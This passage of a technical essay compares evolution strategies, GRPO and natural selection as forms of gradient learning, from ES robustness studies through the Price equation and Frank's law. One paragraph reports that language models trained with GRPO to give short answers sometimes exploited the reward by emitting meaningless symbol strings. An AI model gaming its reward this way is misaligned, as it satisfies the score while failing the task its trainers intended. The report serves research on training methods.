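Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested this difference on simple landscapes with two parameters. One was shaped like a donut, with a score that rose toward the centre but dropped to zero in a small hole around the peak. With a wide cloud (σ = 0.16), the evolution strategy moved its centre into the hole, where the score was zero, because most of the surrounding copies landed on the high ring. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, much like ordinary gradient-following.

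The best cloud size depended on the landscape. On a landscape with a series of small peaks leading to a large one, the wide cloud passed over the small peaks, while the tiny cloud and the gradient method got stuck on the first. On a ridge that grew higher but narrower, the gradient method reached the end, while the wide cloud stopped early because too many copies fell off the sides.

Another landscape had a gap with no reward and no slope. A wide cloud could cross it because some copies landed on the far side. Gradient-following could also cross if the researchers added momentum, which keeps a search moving in its previous direction. But when they removed the high ground beyond the gap, momentum still carried the search over the edge, while the wide cloud stayed where it was.

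Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a single network by gradients to make rewarded actions more likely. They took ten networks from each method, all with scores of about 6,000. They made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each network and tested each copy 100 times. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from the other two methods.

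This is good evidence that networks with equal scores can differ in how well they tolerate changes to their weights. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since TRPO differs from the evolution strategy in many ways besides what it averages over. TRPO's networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO makes no random changes to weights and the genetic algorithm does. The toy landscapes isolate the cause better, because the researchers could change σ without changing the rest of the method.

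*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) offers a counterargument. A finite-difference method estimates a slope by changing the parameters and measuring how the score changes. The paper shows that, as the population grows, the evolution strategy's estimate converges to a finite-difference estimate that subtracts the centre's score from each copy's score. But both estimates use the same cloud of copies, so if the cloud is wide, both measure an average over a wide region. The proof therefore doesn't remove the difference between an average over a cloud and the slope at a single point.

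A related method, *variational learning*, trains a distribution over weight settings but keeps backpropagation, so it allows a fairer comparison with the ordinary gradient. On many networks, gradient descent with a constant step size ρ settles where the sharpest curvature is about 2/ρ, roughly the limit beyond which its steps become unstable. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that variational learning escapes sharp minima where gradient descent gets stuck and reaches flatter ones.

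The average step depends on the cloud's shape as well as its width. Creating separate random changes for billions of weights requires a lot of memory traffic, so a method called EGGROLL builds the changes to each weight matrix from two much thinner random matrices. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) finds that the average step is then a filtered version of the gradient. This step may not be the slope of any single score, and it can push the model away from a local optimum.

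### Evolution strategies for language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained large language models with billions of weights using only 30 altered copies per step. Earlier studies had used 10,000 or more copies to train networks with at most a few million weights, and researchers had assumed for years that evolution strategies would be hopeless for large language models.

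Their main comparison was with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and backpropagation makes the better answers more likely. All the answers come from the same weights, so GRPO averages over questions and answers but not over backgrounds.

The test task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO. Later teams found a much smaller gap, or the opposite result:

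| Study | Model | GRPO accuracy on Countdown | Evolution strategy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 74.5% | 75.1% after 100 steps, 78.6% after 300 |

The first two rows concern the same model. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from differences in GRPO software, training settings or evaluation method. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons across two models and four tasks. The accuracy figures therefore don't show a general advantage for averaging over weights.

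The two methods differ more clearly in how models behave after training. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give short answers, rewarding it only for how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, even without a penalty. They suggest that random changes to the weights usually break this kind of trick, so the evolution strategy, which scores a whole cloud of nearby weights, gives it little credit. They also suggest that GRPO's random choice of each word gives it more chances to find such a trick. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

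Another difference appears when a model can try a question several times. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared the methods on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning usually did better on a single attempt, but the evolution strategy typically drew level at two attempts and then moved ahead. Ba and colleagues found the same pattern with matched amounts of computing. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, they measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer, averaged over six tests:

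| Llama model | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| After GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| After the evolution strategy | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO made the model more reliable on questions it could often answer already, but less likely to find rare correct answers. Hayes and colleagues attribute the evolution strategy's wider coverage to its search for regions where changing the weights does little harm. That is plausible, but GRPO also changes the probabilities of answers directly and tends to concentrate them on a few answers. This narrowing may explain some of the difference, and that part would remain even if the evolution strategy used a very small cloud.

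### Distance and drift

The two methods produce very different weights, but this may not mean that they find different solutions. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn and measured how far its weights moved. The evolution strategy moved them 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction. Yet accuracy never collapsed when the researchers blended the two final models in varying proportions.

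Most of this distance turns out to be random drift. Thirty copies cannot reveal the effects of four billion separate weights, so each step also moves the model in countless directions that have little to do with the task. If the score were completely flat, the expected squared distance after *T* steps would be

squared distance = (step size)² × *T* × number of weights ÷ *N*

With a step size of 0.00075, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 86.6. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. Scores that were pure noise would have moved the model almost as far, so the distance is very weak evidence about what the method learned.

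Researchers disagree about whether the drift does harm. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, its performance on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10 percent from its best level, while performance under GRPO stayed stable. They blame the large, widespread changes in the weights. Ba and colleagues reply that this evidence came from one model, one task and a small training set, and that overfitting explains the drop better. In their own tests, performance on other tasks mostly held up, and they could undo most of the smaller weight changes with little loss on the trained task.

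Hoy and colleagues found mixed results. After all four tasks, the evolution strategy had lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Random drift is evidently harmless in many directions, but enough of it can damage abilities that the training score does not measure.

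Dailey and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the training, all 30 altered copies did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Random changes of this size almost always do damage. But with so many weights, all the changes have nearly the same length and do a similar amount of general damage. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared damage, and the remaining differences indicate which directions are better. The program then takes a much smaller step, in which the useful parts of the 30 changes add up and most of the rest cancels. Even so, Dailey and colleagues estimate that each step moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one.

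Smaller changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training went much more slowly. The number of puzzles a model solves jumps up and down with tiny changes in its weights, and at small distances these jumps hide the broader trend. Averaging over a wide cloud of weights smooths out the jumps and gives a useful slope, which the count of solved puzzles doesn't have at a single point.

This benefit differs from the preference for robust solutions that Lehman and colleagues found. Dailey and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the broad landscape has the same curvature everywhere, so the cloud's average slope equals the slope at its centre. If that model is accurate, evolution strategies improve language models mainly by making a noisy estimate of the ordinary gradient of a smoothed score. To find out whether evolution strategies also favour robust solutions at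 this scale, researchers could train the same language model with clouds of several sizes until the scores match, then compare how much random changes lower those scores.

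## Can selection and gradient learning be written as one equation?

An evolution strategy changes a model's weights according to the covariance between random changes in those weights and the scores of the altered copies. Selection similarly changes the average value of a trait in a population according to the covariance between the trait and fitness. Frank uses this similarity to write natural selection, evolution strategies and ordinary gradient descent as one formula. He starts from the Price equation, which follows from the definition of an average.

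### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population and has the trait value θ*ᵢ*, so the mean trait is the sum of *qᵢ* × θ*ᵢ*. A generation later, the descendants of type *i* make up a share *q*′*ᵢ* and have the mean value θ′*ᵢ*. The change in the mean is

sum of (*q*′*ᵢ* × θ′*ᵢ*) − sum of (*qᵢ* × θ*ᵢ*)

Adding and subtracting the sum of *q*′*ᵢ* × θ*ᵢ* splits this change into two parts:

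change in mean = sum of (change in *qᵢ* × θ*ᵢ*) + sum of (*q*′*ᵢ* × change in θ*ᵢ*)

The same algebra gave the division of mean fitness into Fisher's part and the remainder. To bring in selection, let *wᵢ* be the relative fitness of type *i*, defined as *q*′*ᵢ* ÷ *qᵢ*. Relative fitness averages 1 across the population, and the share of type *i* changes by *qᵢ* × (*wᵢ* − 1). Substituting this turns the split into the Price equation:

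change in mean = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w* × Δθ)

Cov(*w*, θ), the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, measures the effect of selection. E(*w* × Δθ), the average difference between parents and offspring with each parent weighted by its fitness, measures changes during transmission.

For example, a meadow has equal numbers of plants that are 10, 20 and 30 cm tall, which leave one, two and three seedlings respectively. Mean fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If seedlings grew exactly as tall as their parents, the mean height would rise from 20 to 23.3 cm. This rise of 3.3 cm equals the covariance between relative fitness and height. If a dry summer makes every seedling 2 cm shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −2 cm and the mean rises by only 1.3 cm.

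These numbers had to add up because *w* measures how each type's share changed. The equation would still hold if the tall plants had left more seedlings by luck.

### Frank's law

Frank next fits a regression of relative fitness on the trait. The slope of a regression is the covariance divided by the variance of the trait, so

Cov(*w*, θ) = slope × variance

In the meadow, relative fitness rises by 0.05 per centimetre and the variance in height is 66.7 square centimetres. Their product is 3.3, as before.

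With several traits, the slope becomes a list of partial regression coefficients, *f*, and the variance becomes a table, *M*, of the variances and covariances of all the traits. The change in one trait is then the sum of all the slopes, each multiplied by the covariance between its trait and the changing trait. A trait that has no effect on fitness can therefore change if it covaries with one that does.

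The haploid population with 40 percent AB, 40 percent ab and 10 percent each of Ab and aB shows how this works. The average effects there were 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B. The presence of A has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.15 with the presence of B, which gives

0.25 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.035

Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.07 gives the increase in A's frequency, about 0.033. Nearly two thirds of this increase comes from B. The list *f* contains the average effects, which separate A's contribution from B's, but multiplying by *M* adds back the credit that A gets for occurring with B.

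Frank calls *f* the force and *M* the metric, because *M* determines how far a push of a given strength moves the population. If a trait hardly varies, even strong selection barely moves its mean. He calls the transmission term the bias, *b*, and adds a noise term for chance. The result is what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

change = *M f* + *b* + noise

Frank argues that the law still applies when a population is so uniform that its regression slopes become gradients, because the update depends on the population only through *M*, *f* and *b*. If an engineer supplies the same three quantities without a population, the parameters move the same way.

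But as the members become alike, their variances shrink toward zero, and *M* shrinks with them. A population of identical plants doesn't respond to selection. In natural selection, *M* is a property of the population, but gradient descent keeps moving only because an engineer replaces the vanishing variance with a chosen step size. Frank recognizes this difference and treats the choice of *M* as one of the main ways learning algorithms differ.

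### Gradient descent, Newton's method and Adam

Frank fits a long list of algorithms into the law. A few of them show the pattern:

| Method | Metric *M* | Force *f* | Bias *b* | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances in the population | Regression slopes of fitness | Differences between parents and offspring | Chance in survival and reproduction |
| Gradient descent | One step size for all weights | Slopes of the loss, with the sign reversed | None | None |
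| Stochastic gradient descent | One step size for all weights | The same | None | Sampling error of the mini-batch |
| Newton's method | Inverse curvature of the loss | The same | None | None |
| Adam | A separate step size for each weight | The same | Momentum from earlier steps | Sampling error of the mini-batch |

The taxi program shows the effect of the metric. The force is 12 on *w* and 6 on the fixed charge, so gradient descent raised both, although *w* already had its ideal value.

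Newton's method also uses the curvature, which measures how each slope changes as each parameter changes. Raising *w* by 1 raises the slope for *w* by 10 and the slope for the fixed charge by 4. Raising the fixed charge by 1 raises these slopes by 4 and 2. Inverting this two-by-two table gives a metric with the rows (0.5, −1) and (−1, 2.5), and so the step

change in *w* = 0.5 × 12 − 1 × 6 = 0

change in fixed charge = −1 × 12 + 2.5 × 6 = 3

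Newton's method leaves *w* unchanged and finds the perfect program. It needs only one step because this loss has the same curvature everywhere. The −1 in the metric removes the part of the push on *w* due to the low fixed charge.

Adam keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's recent slopes and a running average *v* of their squares. It then moves the parameter by

change = −(step size) × *m* ÷ (√*v* + a tiny constant)

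If the slopes stayed at −12 and −6 for many steps, √*v* would approach 12 and 6, and both parameters would rise by the same amount. Adam thus evens out differences in scale, but its metric has no entries that link one parameter to another, so it can't correct for the fact that the slope for *w* is due to the fixed charge.

Frank stresses that selection resembles Newton's method, since both multiply a list of slopes by a table that he interprets as inverse curvature. But the curvature in Newton's method is that of the loss, while in selection it is that of the population's own distribution, which is sharply peaked when a trait varies little. The two tables can have opposite effects. In the A and B population, selection's table gave A credit that belonged to B, whereas in the taxi program Newton's table removed such misplaced credit.

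Selection doesn't tend to improve its metric either. Frank notes that strong selection uses up variation in the direction where the population is making progress, and that mutation may take a long time to restore it. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES avoids this problem by reshaping its cloud of copies during the search. The cloud's covariances typically come to approximate the inverse curvature of the score, so CMA-ES resembles Newton's method much more than natural selection does.

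### From a regression slope to a gradient

A regression slope summarizes a whole population, while a gradient describes a single point. When the population follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), a result called Stein's lemma connects them exactly. If a parameter θ has a bell-curve distribution and *W*(θ) is a smooth score, then

Cov(θ, *W*) = variance of θ × mean of *W*′(θ)

where *W*′ is the slope of the score. The proof uses a special property of the bell curve, whose own slope at any point equals its height times −(θ − mean) ÷ variance. The covariance is the average of (θ − mean) × *W*, so this property turns it into an integral of *W* times the slope of the curve. Integration by parts then moves the slope from the curve to *W*.

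Dividing both sides by the variance shows that the regression slope equals the average gradient across the population. Suppose the score is θ³ and the mean of θ is 1. The gradient at the mean is 3, and the average gradient is 3 × (1 + variance). With a variance of 1 the regression slope is 6, and with a variance of 0.01 it is 3.03. As the variance shrinks, the slope approaches the gradient at the mean. *Direct From Darwin* points out that many modern evolution strategies rely on this kind of averaging.

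The regression slope is guaranteed to equal the average gradient only if θ is normally distributed. Suppose the score is θ³, and half the population has θ = 0 while the other half has θ = 2. The scores are 0 and 8, so the regression slope is 4, but the gradients are 0 and 12, which average 6. The two differ because the regression slope depends only on the scores of types that exist, whereas a gradient describes what would happen to slightly different types. Alleles at a locus are also separate alternatives, so connecting selection on them to gradient learning requires a different argument.

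### Lande's equation

In 1976, long before Frank's law, Russell Lande derived a gradient equation for traits that many genes affect, such as height or wing length. Ponciano, Godineau and colleagues (2026) go through the derivation in *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function*.

It begins with the breeder's equation, which farmers and geneticists use to predict the result of selective breeding. The selection differential is the difference between the mean of the selected parents, weighted by their offspring, and the mean of the whole generation. Offspring inherit only part of it, and the breeder's equation multiplies it by the heritability, the genetic share of the trait's variance. If the trait follows a bell curve, the selection differential equals the trait's variance times the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness. Combining the two gives

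change in mean trait = variance × heritability × slope of log mean fitness

The slope here measures how log mean fitness would change if the whole bell curve shifted slightly and kept its shape.

Suppose the best wing length for a bird is 8 mm above the population's mean. Wing length has a variance of 4, and fitness follows a bell curve centered on the best length, with a variance of 12. The slope of log mean fitness is then 8 ÷ (12 + 4) = 0.5. If the heritability is also 0.5, the mean rises by 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 mm in one generation.

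For a single bird of average wing length, the slope of log fitness is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67. The population's slope is gentler because it averages over birds with different wing lengths, including some already close to the best length. Ponciano and colleagues describe the mean trait as moving on a fitness surface smoothed by the population's variation. An evolution strategy follows a smoothed score in much the same way.

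Vanchurin derives Lande's equation from the Price equation by a shorter route, treating fitness as a straight line near the mean. This replaces the slope across the population with the slope at the mean, which is accurate only when the population's spread is small compared with the distance over which the fitness surface bends. For these birds, the approximation would predict a rise of 1.33 mm.

Vanchurin then treats the covariance table as a metric and asks how it might depend on random fluctuations in the slopes. If the metric does not depend on the fluctuations, evolution resembles stochastic gradient descent. If it shrinks in proportion to their covariance, evolution resembles natural gradient descent, and if it shrinks with the square root of that covariance, evolution resembles the Adam optimizer.

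### Alleles and on-off units

For alleles, the variance in *M* takes a simple form. In a haploid population, score each organism 1 if it has allele A and 0 if it doesn't. If A has frequency *p*, the mean score is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). When the loci are independent, A's average effect is the derivative of mean fitness, *W*, with respect to *p*. The selection term of the Price equation then becomes

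change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (∂*W*/∂*p*) ÷ *W*

Using the earlier table of A and B fitnesses, suppose *p* is 0.5 and B's frequency *q* is 0.9. The average effect of A is then 0.17, and mean fitness is 1.085. The formula gives an increase in *p* of 0.25 × 0.17 ÷ 1.085, or about 0.039. Counting offspring directly gives the same increase, since carriers of A have a mean fitness of 1.17 and their share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.17 ÷ 1.085, or 0.539.

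B's average effect is 0.15, nearly as large as A's, but its frequency rises by only about 0.012 because so many organisms already have B that its variance is just 0.09. Gradient ascent with one step size would change *p* and *q* by nearly equal amounts, whereas selection changes A's frequency three times as much as B's.

Sewall Wright published the diploid version of this formula, which has an extra factor of one half. Ponciano and colleagues point out that *p*(1 − *p*)/2 plays the same role in Wright's equation as variance times heritability does in Lande's. *The gene's-eye view of quantitative genetics* (2025) connects the two more directly by deriving Lande's equation from allele frequencies at many loci. In this derivation, the genetic variance is a constant times the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across loci.

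A similar formula appears in reinforcement learning. Suppose a network contains a unit that switches on at random with probability *p*, which a parameter *s* controls through the S-shaped curve *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ˢ). A policy-gradient method adjusts *s* to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A standard identity, which Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, use in their proofs, states that the slope of the mean loss equals a covariance. One of the two quantities in this covariance is the loss. The other is the slope of the log-probability of what the unit did, which for this unit is 1 − *p* when it is on and −*p* when it is off. With reward in place of loss, the update becomes

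change in *s* = step size × *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean reward when on − mean reward when off)

If two independent units represent A and B, and the fitness table gives the reward, the slope for A's unit at the same frequencies is 0.25 × 0.17 = 0.0425, which equals the increase in the allele's frequency before dividing by mean fitness. The program also draws a new state for B's unit on every trial, so the score for A's unit is averaged over backgrounds, as an allele's is. Random units, unlike the ordinary weights around them, are an exception to the rule that training evaluates each part of a network in a single background.

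However, the update changes *s*, while selection changes *p*. For small changes, *p* changes *p*(1 − *p*) times as fast as *s*, so the policy gradient moves *p* in proportion to the square of *p*(1 − *p*). The square is a quarter of *p*(1 − *p*) when *p* is 0.5, and about a hundredth of it when *p* is 0.01. A unit that is almost always off therefore learns far more slowly than a rare allele with the same advantage would spread.

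### The replicator equation and the natural gradient

Natural gradient descent removes this mismatch by measuring each step by how much it changes the probabilities. Raising *s* by 1 takes *p* from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.99 to only 0.996. The natural gradient corrects for this by dividing the slope by the Fisher information, which for this unit is *p*(1 − *p*). The change in *s* is then the step size times the difference in mean reward. For small steps, *p* changes by *p*(1 − *p*) times that amount, as it does under selection.

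Raab and colleagues compare following the ordinary gradient to planning a route from Rome to Chicago on a flat grid of latitude and longitude. The cities have nearly the same latitude, so the shortest route on the grid runs west, but the shortest route on the globe starts out to the northwest.

Their main result connects the natural gradient with the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in continuous time:

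rate of change of a type's frequency = frequency × (mean loss − the type's loss)

Under the replicator equation, types with lower loss than average become more common. If there are very many types, a computer can't track every frequency. It can only store a few parameters that specify a distribution within some family, such as the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the replicator equation may take the population out of that family. Raab and colleagues proved that natural gradient descent follows the replicator equation as closely as the family allows, in the sense that it minimizes the average squared error in the types' growth rates.

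The two random units show what this means. Let both be on half the time, so that the four combinations are equally common and the mean reward is 1.025:

| Combination | Growth rate under the replicator equation | Closest rate with independent units |
|---|---|---|
| AB | +0.175 | +0.10 |
| Ab | −0.125 | −0.05 |
| aB | −0.025 | +0.05 |
| ab | −0.025 | −0.10 |

The rates in the last column come from a least-squares regression on A and B. Its slopes, 0.05 and 0.15, are the average effects that Fisher's regression gives for the same population. The natural gradient gives the exact changes in both frequencies, but it loses the tendency of A and B to occur together, because independent units can't represent it. Rapid recombination discards the same information in a sexual population.

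This loss slows improvement. Mean reward rises at a rate equal to the total variance in reward (0.011875) under the replicator equation, but equal to only the additive variance (0.00625) under the natural gradient with independent units.

*Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) proves that the replicator equation and the natural gradient of mean fitness coincide exactly for normally distributed populations, under assumptions that keep them so. To show that their method can replace a simulated population, Raab and colleagues tried it with such a population on a test function with many local minima. They estimated the slopes from 40 points drawn at each step. They warn that the best fit within a badly chosen family of distributions may still be useless.

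The theorem links selection mathematically to a learning algorithm, but it doesn't cover the usual training of a neural network. It concerns a distribution over candidates, whereas ordinary training updates one list of weights by the ordinary gradient. Calculating the exact natural gradient for a large network also takes a great deal of computation, because its table of Fisher information has an entry for every pair of parameters, which means a billion billion entries for a billion parameters.

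### How fast fitness rises and loss falls

Fisher's fundamental theorem also has a counterpart in training. In continuous-time gradient descent, each parameter moves downhill at a speed equal to its slope, so the loss falls at a rate equal to the sum of the squared slopes, which is the squared length of the gradient. For the taxi program, this is 12² + 6² = 180. A step size of 0.01 should lower the loss by about 1.8. The actual fall was 1.7 because the slopes became gentler along the way.

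For independent haploid loci, the additive variance in fitness is

sum of *p*(1 − *p*) × (average effect)²

This is also a sum of squared slopes, but each square is weighted by the variance at its locus. In Frank's general formula, which covers both cases, the gain is the force times the metric times the force. When *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.9, A accounts for 78 percent of the additive variance but only 56 percent of the squared length of the gradient.

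When the training examples stay fixed, the squared length of the gradient gives the whole rate at which the loss falls, but Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in allele frequencies. Other effects can outweigh that part, as in the population that becomes more selfish. The same can happen in training if changing the weights also changes the loss function. When two programs learn by playing against each other, each step improves a program against the previous version of its opponent, but its results may still get worse because the opponent has changed too.

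### Is the unification only notation?

No observation could contradict the Price equation, so two processes that both obey it may still work differently. Frank accepts this and presents his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical claim. At the end of the derivation, he describes it as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

The partition is even less constrained for a single network than for a population, where the data determine the covariances and regression slopes. Almost any rule for updating a network's weights can be written in the law's form. A useless program that set every weight to 7 would satisfy the law, with zero force and a bias of 7 minus the current weight. Some algorithms can also be partitioned in more than one way. Frank counts Adam's momentum as bias, but by his own algebra Adam's step is proportional to the metric times the running average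 of slopes, so one could equally call that average the force and set the bias to zero.

The Price equation also covers only one step at a time. Suppose that in the meadow the 20 cm plants leave four seedlings each and the others leave one. Fitness and height then have no covariance, so the mean stays at 20 cm, but the variance falls by half, which changes how the population will respond to selection in the next generation. The law organizes the results of each step but doesn't supply them, so a biologist needs a model of inheritance and fitness to predict that response, and an engineer has to calculate a new gradient from the network.

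*Direct From Darwin* makes a related criticism, calling the law "taxonomic rather than generative". The law identifies an algorithm's parts and their counterparts in evolution, but it doesn't specify what kind of reproduction or fitness landscape would make a population behave like the algorithm, or whether any would. For example, Adam fits Frank's law, but *Direct From Darwin* finds that Adam's momentum term must change before the algorithm can represent an evolving population. The paper also objects that Frank adds noise to his equation without deriving it from genetic drift, the random change in frequencies from one generation to the next.

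This criticism is largely right. The noise in a mini-batch depends on which inputs the program happens to draw, while drift depends on which organisms happen to reproduce. Giving both the same symbol doesn't show that they have the same size, pattern or effects.

Frank values the law for the insight and unity it brings to scattered results. It helps explain why the same quantities, such as Fisher information, keep appearing in different fields. It also turns the design of algorithms into a series of choices about the metric, force, bias and noise. He hopes that advances in one field will help others, and suggests that the methods used in computing to estimate curvature might shed light on evolution.

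One of Frank's examples shows the appeal and limits of this approach. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms whose genes had to match a single target. In Frank's simplified version, the genome is a string of 20 binary digits, so a random genome has about one chance in a million of matching. A near miss is no fitter than a complete failure, so selection has no fitness gradient to follow. The organisms can also learn by changing digits at random during their lives, although they pass on only their original genes. Those that start closer to the target are more likely to find it, so with learning, fitness rises gradually toward the target. Frank's law describes this neatly, since the only change is that fitness depends on the state after learning, but Hinton and Nowlan discovered the effect without the law nearly forty years earlier.

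The more informative results in this area add assumptions that could be false. Stein's lemma assumes a normal distribution, the allele-frequency formula assumes independent loci, and the theorem of Raab and colleagues assumes the natural gradient. Each result identifies conditions under which selection matches a form of gradient learning.

Frank's law also applies outside those conditions, but there it can hide important differences, because the equation does not specify whether a part's score comes from many backgrounds or from one. In the evenly split population of two-weight networks, for example, the average force on *w*₁ had the opposite sign to the force in a single network with *w*₂ = 0.5, yet both are correct values of *f*.

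## Is training like selection among genes or among whole genomes?

Frank's law does not specify how many backgrounds a score is averaged over. In nature, that number depends mainly on how a species reproduces. In asexual populations, an allele stays with the same other genes for generations, so selection in effect compares whole genomes. Sexual reproduction puts the allele into new combinations of genes, and it spreads if it does well on average across many of them. Several proofs show that some form of natural selection is equivalent to gradient descent, but most of them concern asexual populations.

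### A gradient step from random mutations

We can treat the taxi program as an organism whose genome is two numbers, *w* = 2 and *b* = 0, and whose fitness is the negative of its loss. In each generation, the parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and only one of them survives. If the mutant is fitter than the copy by *d*, its chance of surviving is 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ), which is one half when the two are equally fit.

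Suppose a mutation shifts each number up or down by 0.01. The slopes of fitness are 12 for *w* and 6 for *b*, so the four equally likely mutants do roughly as follows:

| Change in *w* | Change in *b* | Change in fitness | Mutant survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.18 | 54.5% |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.06 | 51.5% |
| −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 48.5% |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.18 | 45.5% |

Averaged over the four, *w* rises by 0.0003 per generation and *b* by 0.00015. The ratio is 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of the slopes, although no part of the process calculates a slope. In general, every small mutation is as likely as its exact opposite, so the two would cancel if they survived equally often. They don't, and the difference in survival is proportional to the slope of fitness in that direction. The result is

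average step = constant × variance of the mutations × gradient of fitness

Individual steps are extremely noisy. If the slopes stayed the same, the expected progress in *w* would take about 550 generations to match the typical random drift in *w*.

The derivation rests on six assumptions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
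- Mutations are equally likely in all directions.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population has only one or two members at a time.
- Organisms do not exchange genes.

Real natural selection doesn't fully satisfy any of these conditions, but some of the departures matter little. If mutations favour certain directions, the average step follows a distorted gradient. If mutations are larger, selection responds to the slope over a short distance instead of at a point. Fitness that depends on the rest of the population is a bigger problem, and makes evolution more like training programs by having them play against each other.

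The derivation can also fail in a larger asexual population, because several mutants may compete at once and a good mutation can lose to a better one in another organism. It still works if each mutation takes over or dies out before the next arises. It also works if recombination eventually mixes all the genes in the population. Mutations can then spread or vanish separately, and those with better effects are more likely to spread, so the population's average movement again follows the gradient.

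The derivation gives the same answer with and without sex because it assumes tiny mutations, which removes the interactions that would make the answers differ. Raising *w* by 0.01 changes the taxi program's loss by about 0.12, and raising *b* by 0.01 changes it by about 0.06, but the interaction between the two changes is only 0.0004. Halving the mutations would halve their separate effects and quarter the interaction. With vanishingly small mutations, all members of the population have practically the same background. The derivation therefore doesn't prove that gradient descent also matches selection among genes.

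### Correlated noise

Another objection to calling this process stochastic gradient descent is that its noise comes from mutation and survival, which produce a different pattern of noise than choosing examples for a mini-batch does.

Suppose that traffic affects taxi fares, so no program can fit every trip, and that the program's fixed charge is the sum of two weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂. On any trip, both weights have the same slope. Once their sum reaches its best value, the slopes average zero over all trips. A mini-batch with many slow trips still raises both weights, and one with many fast trips lowers both. The weights move by the same amount each time, so the gap between them never changes. In the mutation model, a mutant with a higher *b*₁ and a lower *b*₂ is as likely as one with both higher. The overall slope is zero in both directions, so tiny mutations survive equally often and the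 two weights drift independently.

Organisms live in particular conditions, not average ones, so a defender of the equivalence can argue that a sample of conditions could produce the same correlations as a sample of trips. It can produce similar ones, but only if the conditions last. Suppose a certain season favours higher values of both weights, so that mutants that raise both survive 60 percent of the time, mutants that lower both 40 percent, and mixed mutants 50 percent. Other seasons favour lower values to the same extent. If only one mutant is tested each season, the changes in the two weights remain uncorrelated, because mutations that move the weights together survive no more often overall than mutations that move them apart. If 100 mutants are tested in succession each season, the correlation between the total changes is about 0.33, and with 1,000 it is about 0.83, compared with exactly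 1 in mini-batch training.

Whether such details matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. The defender can point out that engineers already use many variants of gradient descent, but Adam and plain gradient descent train at different speeds and can find different solutions, even though both follow slopes. The mutation model should be expected to follow the gradient, because it tries tiny changes equally in all directions, so only the slope of fitness can favor one direction over another. The derivation is good evidence that selection by small mutations tends to move uphill, but much weaker evidence that selection shares more specific properties of mini-batch training, such as how well it copes with large steps.

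### Proofs from physics and genetics

Whitelam and colleagues proved a similar result earlier, in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). They mutated all the weights of a network and used the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles at a given temperature, to decide whether to keep the mutant. The rule always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, more often at high temperatures. When the mutations are small, this process is equivalent to gradient descent with added noise.

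At zero temperature, the rule accepts only improvements and is equivalent to "clipped" gradient descent, which limits the length of the steps. About half of all tiny mutations are improvements on any smooth slope, however steep, so a steeper slope no longer produces a longer average step. The result holds for each network separately. Whitelam and colleagues also trained populations, but the members did not need to exchange information for each to follow the gradient on average.

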